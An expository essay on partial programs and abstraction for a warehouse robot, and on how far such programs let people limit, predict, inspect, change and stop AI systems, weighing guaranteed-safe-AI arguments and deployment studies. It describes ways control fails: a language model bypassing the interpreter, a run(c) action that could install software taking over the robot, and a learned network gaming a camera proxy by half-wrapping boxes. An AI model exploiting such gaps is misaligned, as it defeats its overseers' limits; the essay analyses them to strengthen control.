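- Whenever the robot has finished its deliveries so far, a high-level action is possible exactly when its detailed program can run to completion.
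- Every complete run of that program changes the translated fluents exactly as the high-level theory says.

The warehouse example passes the check. At the start, every box is on its own shelf, so none is home. Between deliveries, the robot is at the home shelf with an empty hand, so it can fetch any box that isn't home. If b is already home, the program can't start, because its first step would move the robot to the shelf where it already is. After a delivery, b is home, it is intact because the robot wrapped it, and the other boxes haven't moved.

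If the program could also skip the wrapping, the last condition would fail, because one complete run would leave b broken. Removing "intact" from the definition of Home(b) would make the conditions hold again, but a proof that every box is home would then no longer show that any box is intact.

Suppose the abstraction is sound, and the high-level theory proves that a sequence of deliveries is possible and brings every box home. Then the detailed programs can carry out that sequence, and every complete run of them brings every box home. The robot may still need to look ahead within a delivery, because even in a program that can finish, some choices may lead to dead ends.

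The conclusion also applies only between deliveries. If a delivery program broke a box and repaired it before finishing, the high-level theory would not show the break. Proving that a box never breaks, even for a moment, requires checking the detailed program.

A complete abstraction works in the other direction. If we can prove from the detailed theory that some way of carrying out the deliveries achieves the translated goal, we can prove from the high-level theory that the deliveries achieve the original goal. Suppose the high-level theory leaves open whether b7 starts at home, but the detailed theory places it on shelf s7. The abstraction can still be sound, because nothing in the high-level theory is false. But it isn't complete, because we can prove that delivering b7 is possible only from the detailed theory. Failing to find a high-level proof is then only weak evidence that the robot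 can't do the task.

These conditions are stricter than Marthi and colleagues' angelic descriptions, in which one compound task can lead to several different states. The conditions require every complete run of a program to have the same high-level effect. If the number of wrapping sheets were a high-level fact, a single action couldn't represent both wrapped and plain deliveries.

The conditions on actions can also be difficult to check, because they concern every state that the robot could reach by completing high-level actions. Checking them requires reasoning about all the executions of a program, which is undecidable in general. *A Syntactic Approach to Computing Complete and Sound Abstraction* (2024) addresses the related problem of computing an abstraction.

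Abstraction can make supervision easier too. In *Hierarchical Agent Supervision*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2018) obtain the maximally permissive supervisor by first finding a supervisor for the high-level model alone, then refining each of its actions separately. This works when the controllability of each high-level action correctly reflects that of its detailed program. In the warehouse, the supervisor could first settle which deliveries to allow and then which steps to allow within each one, without considering every combination of steps across deliveries.

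## How far do partial programs make an AI system controllable?

People control an AI system to the extent that they can limit, predict, inspect, change and stop what it does. A partial program helps with all five:

| People can | Example from the warehouse |
| --- | --- |
| limit | delete the option to leave a box unwrapped |
| predict | read in the program that the robot will wrap every box before dropping it, even if the order of deliveries is open |
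| inspect | compare a record of the robot's actions with the program |
| change | add a step that weighs each box, without retraining anything |
| stop | have the interpreter issue no further actions |

A controllable system doesn't necessarily behave well. For example, a robot that carries out a bad program exactly is under its author's control, but it may still break every box it handles.

### The case for control by permitted behaviour

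Partial programs have their strongest claim as a way of setting limits. Suppose a planner, a learner or a language model proposes each action, and an interpreter carries it out only if the program allows it at that point. If the program has at least one complete run, then:

1. Before the robot acts, its history is empty, and every permitted run begins with the empty history.
2. Whenever the robot's history is the beginning of a permitted run, the interpreter adds an action only if the longer history is also the beginning of a permitted run.
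3. Therefore, every history the robot can produce is the beginning of a permitted run.

(Without lookahead, the robot may reach a dead end, but it still can't take a step that the program excludes.)

The proof holds wherever the proposals come from. A far more capable language model might find a quicker delivery round, but it couldn't make the robot drop an unwrapped box if the program never allows that. Penalties and written instructions don't provide that guarantee.

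The proof assumes that the robot can act only through the interpreter. If the language model can also send commands straight to the robot's motors, the program no longer limits what the robot does. Someone may also add a way around the interpreter later. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that anyone can turn an advisory tool into an agent by adding a simple loop. For example, a planner that only prints delivery schedules can start moving boxes once a manager connects its output to the robot.

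Even with a single route, the proof covers only the robot's actions. People usually care more about the results, and a guarantee about results also needs a correct model of what the actions do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems with such guarantees. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, and a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier then proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. An action theory is a simple world model, so many of the objections to this proposal also apply to Golog programs and task networks.

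### When the action theory is false

Suppose the action theory includes the axiom that a wrapped box never breaks, but the wrapping turns brittle in cold weather. In winter, the robot could follow its program exactly and still break half the boxes.

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson makes this point about formal proofs in general. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software wouldn't fail because of its own bugs. The proofs didn't cover the landing itself or what would happen if a transistor failed. According to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about 20% of the risk that a Mars mission will fail.

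Supporters of guarantees reply that a model can be incomplete and still be true. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends a sound over-approximation, a model that allows for everything that could happen and perhaps some things that couldn't. In the warehouse, the author could write a model in which any dropped box may break unless it is wrapped and the temperature is above 5°C. If the wrapping is reliable above that temperature, the author doesn't need to know exactly when it fails. But on cold days no strategy that drops boxes can guarantee they arrive intact, so the robot leaves them all on their shelves, including many that would have survived.

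The author can also add a monitor that compares what happens with what the model predicts and switches to a more cautious policy when they differ. The robot could stop delivering as soon as one wrapped box breaks. This limits the damage but can't prevent the first breakage, so it is a poor defence where a single failure would be a disaster.

Dalrymple and colleagues also show how doubt about the model weakens a guarantee. Suppose the chance that the model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and a proof says that the robot is safe for n steps. The robot is then actually safe with a probability of at least

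(1 − ε)ⁿ

Each delivery takes five actions. If ε is one in a thousand, the guarantee for ten deliveries is about 95%, but for a thousand deliveries it is below 1%. The true chance of success may be much higher, because a wrong prediction doesn't always break a box, but the proof now guarantees little. One remedy is to verify the robot for a short period at a time and shut it down if the next check fails. This interrupts the robot more often, and ε still has to be estimated from experience.

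### Actions that are too broad

The robot's gripper software sometimes crashes, so the author adds a primitive action, run(c), that runs any command c on the robot's computer:

```
if the gripper software has crashed:
    π c. run(c)
```

With this addition, the interpreter permits a command that opens the gripper while it is holding an unwrapped box, and another that installs software that controls the robot from then on. The proof above still holds for the named actions, but the program now excludes almost nothing that the robot can physically do.

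A better action theory wouldn't solve this, because it would have to predict the effect of every possible command, and no algorithm can do that for arbitrary programs. Some researchers have argued from similar results that nobody could ensure that a superintelligent AI system is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, from the Cambridge research centre CSER, answers that engineers reason successfully about particular programs every day. In an online discussion of Dickson's essay, Steve Omohundro, whom Dickson criticises, adds that people can design their systems to be easy to verify. For example, the warehouse author could replace run(c) with restart_gripper, a single action with known effects.

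The drawback is that the robot can make only the repairs that someone foresaw. If its camera software crashes and nobody planned for that, it has to wait for a person to fix it.

Some companies already accept this restriction. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that had deployed agents based on language models. One agent investigates software faults and writes bug reports for engineers, but can't change the live system. It works through an interface that hides the system's details. Another agent has only the permissions of the person using it.

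### When a step doesn't do what its name suggests

Golog treats wrap(b) as a single action, but on a real robot a neural network may have to move the arm. If its designers reward the network whenever a camera above the box detects plastic, it may learn to lay a sheet over the lid, which is quicker than wrapping the whole box. The interpreter would then record the box as wrapped and allow the robot to drop it, and the box would break. Andre and Russell's mail robot similarly used a navigation routine to stay where it was.

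Wrapping a box properly would be hard to specify in terms of camera images and arm movements. When a system's learned parts are hard to specify, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest specifying the behaviour of the whole system instead. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody can completely define what it means to recognise one.

The warehouse could build a scale into the home shelf and use a gripper that stays shut until the scale registers the box's full weight. If the scale and gripper work, no box falls at the home shelf, however badly the network wraps it. This takes extra equipment and slows each delivery, and it doesn't help if the robot loses its grip on the way.

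If the author can't find a check like this, they may have to test the wrapping itself, perhaps with more cameras. Such a test is a proxy, something easier to measure that usually goes along with proper wrapping. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that proxies often become unreliable once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A simple network might be able to pass the test only by wrapping the box, while a more capable one might find an easier way. The more capable network has the same set of permitted actions, but it can be better at exploiting mistakes in how the author defined them.

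### Harmful choices inside the program

Suppose one box contains bleach and another contains acid. The robot can safely deliver either one alone, but if both leak on the home shelf, they will produce poisonous gas. The program allows the robot to put both there because its author didn't include a fluent for what the boxes contain. The stated goal even requires it, since every box has to reach the home shelf.

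People can only write rules about dangers they have thought of. Once someone notices this danger, they can add the missing fluent and a rule that keeps the two boxes apart. They can then verify the program against that rule or have a supervisor enforce it.

A commenter on Dickson's essay describes a problem that is harder to fix. A program might send a series of ordinary requests over the internet that trigger an unknown bug in someone else's database. Its developers could prove exactly which requests it sends, but to rule out the damage they would also need a model of every system that might receive them.

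The author can guard against some unforeseen harms with a deliberately cautious rule, such as "never put two boxes with unknown contents on the same shelf". This prevents dangerous combinations that nobody has thought of, but it uses more shelves. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* similarly recommends specifying which states the system must avoid rather than everything people value.

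That is practical in a warehouse because there are few kinds of action and their effects are mostly local. It is much harder for a chatbot, since the same advice may help one person and harm another. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots and names power grids and supply chains as better candidates.

### Programs that leave no safe way to continue

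A ban on dangerous actions is not enough if waiting is also dangerous. Suppose the program requires the robot to wrap a box before dropping it. The robot picks up a heavy box and finds that the wrapping has run out. It can't wrap the box and isn't allowed to put it down, so it stands still until its battery runs out and its grip fails. Pressing the stop button would have the same result.

Control engineers deal with this by adding a simple backup controller. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version in which an advanced controller can act freely as long as the backup could still return the system to safety. A check covers the next couple of steps, and the backup takes over before the system reaches a state it couldn't recover from. This is much easier than proving that everything the advanced controller might do is safe in the long run.

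The warehouse backup could carry the box to its original shelf and lower it slowly. The author would have to add a "lower" action, because the original program lets the robot put a box down only by dropping it.

The backup also restricts what the advanced controller can do. If the return journey uses as much power as the outward one, the robot must turn back by the time it has used half its charge. The backup depends on a model too, and the model could be wrong. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest a backup that need only satisfy a smaller set of core safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about the car's surroundings.

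### How much of the world can people model?

Both sides of the dispute over guarantees accept that a proof applies to a model, and that the model may be wrong. They disagree about how many important problems people can model well enough.

Dickson argues that the most serious threats from AI involve people and other complex surroundings. He says that predicting exactly how a new virus would affect someone would require simulating a body of about 36 trillion cells over several years. In 2022, a leading research group could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

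*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a safety check doesn't need such an exact prediction. To show that a virus can't infect people, it would be enough to show that none of its proteins could help it enter a human cell. This check would also rule out some useful gene therapies, but it is a much smaller problem than simulating a body. However, a guarantee against infection wouldn't cover other ways of causing harm, such as inserting a DNA sequence directly into a cell with gene-editing tools, which Dickson mentions.

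Hatfield-Dodds objects that a world model and a specification only shift the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather people studied the possible threats directly. Supporters reply that every approach to safety relies on assumptions, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit. That reply is a good argument for partial programs as a way to inspect and change a system. If wrapped boxes start breaking, an engineer can find and correct the line in the action theory that rules this out. The reply is a weaker argument for trusting the guarantee, because an explicit assumption can still be false.

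The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on such guarantees through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its original aim was to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind "gatekeepers" that verify what it does. In May 2026, the programme's director, Nora Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

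A failure of modelling didn't prompt ARIA's change, but software is a favourable place to start because engineers can describe a firewall far more completely than they can describe a person. Ammann also expects that as AI systems do more of the proof work, trust will depend increasingly on the proofs' specifications and assumptions, which people will have to check carefully. Better theorem provers wouldn't have helped the warehouse author notice the brittle wrapping or the bleach.

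### The objection from general learning

Another objection is that hand-written structure will stop being useful. Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argues that AI researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge into their systems, only for general methods with more computing power to overtake them. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, while many researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go programs had similar success about 20 years later, using search and learning from self-play. In Sutton's view, built-in knowledge helps at first but later holds back progress. A hand-written delivery program might likewise help a weak planner but hinder a strong one.

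Recent results show how far general learning has come. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares language models, without tools, against three leading classical planners on 360 planning problems created for the study in eight domains. The planners had 30 minutes for each problem.

| System | Problems solved | Solved with all names replaced by random strings |
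| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Scorpion Maidu, the best of the classical planners | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

The classical planners are general search programs and had no hand-written methods, so the result shows one general approach catching up with another and doesn't count against hand-written methods. The result also varied a good deal by domain. In the planetary rover domain, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 16 of the 45 problems and Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The language models needed vastly more computing power.

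The models still depended on a written, formal description of the actions. Each model received this description, and a separate program used it to check every plan and discard the invalid ones. Corrêa and colleagues point out that a language model doesn't guarantee that its plans are valid or that it will find a plan if one exists. The results suggest that people may need to write less to help a computer find a plan, but they still have to define which plans are acceptable.

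Sutton's argument is about performance, and it applies best to structure that people write as advice, such as "Deliver the nearest box first", where a learner may well find something better. It applies less well to limits, such as "Never drop an unwrapped box". A learner that delivers faster by ignoring this limit hasn't shown that the limit was a mistake, since the author may have been willing to accept slower deliveries.

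Limits can still reduce a system's performance. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. If he is right, people who insist on fully written and verified software will have to accept worse results on those tasks or find another way to do them safely. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the bitter lesson counts against hard-coded rules of thumb, not against formal methods, because search and learning can help people write the models and proofs.

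ARIA has already acted along these lines: it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for this work and moved the £18 million it had set aside into tools for modelling and verification. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to gain many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA was relying on general learning to produce the proofs, while continuing to invest in ways to state and check them.

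### Fixed procedures in deployed systems

The companies that Pan and colleagues studied had access to capable general models, but in 16 of the 20 case studies, people had still set out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps doctors get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks. The model decides how to carry out each task but not which tasks to do. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and that agent ran in an isolated environment with strict checks.

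In a survey by the same researchers, 68% of deployed agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. In interviews, teams said they deliberately restricted their agents because they valued reliability more than extra capability.

This is good evidence that people find structure useful, but weaker evidence that it gives them firm control. Some of the teams enforced their limits partly through prompts, which a model may not follow. A limit of ten steps also restricts how long an agent can run but not what it can do in each step, and a single run(c) could do a great deal of damage.

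The figures may also be out of date. Pan and colleagues collected them between April and November 2025, partly through their own professional networks, and caution against treating them as fixed rates. Companies may loosen their procedures as models become more reliable, as we would expect from Sutton's account.

But better planning wouldn't remove every reason for the restrictions. The team behind the insurance agent may not learn about a mistake until someone loses money or a patient's approval is delayed. When mistakes take that long to appear, a company has good reason to limit what an agent can do before someone checks its work, even if the agent is usually right.
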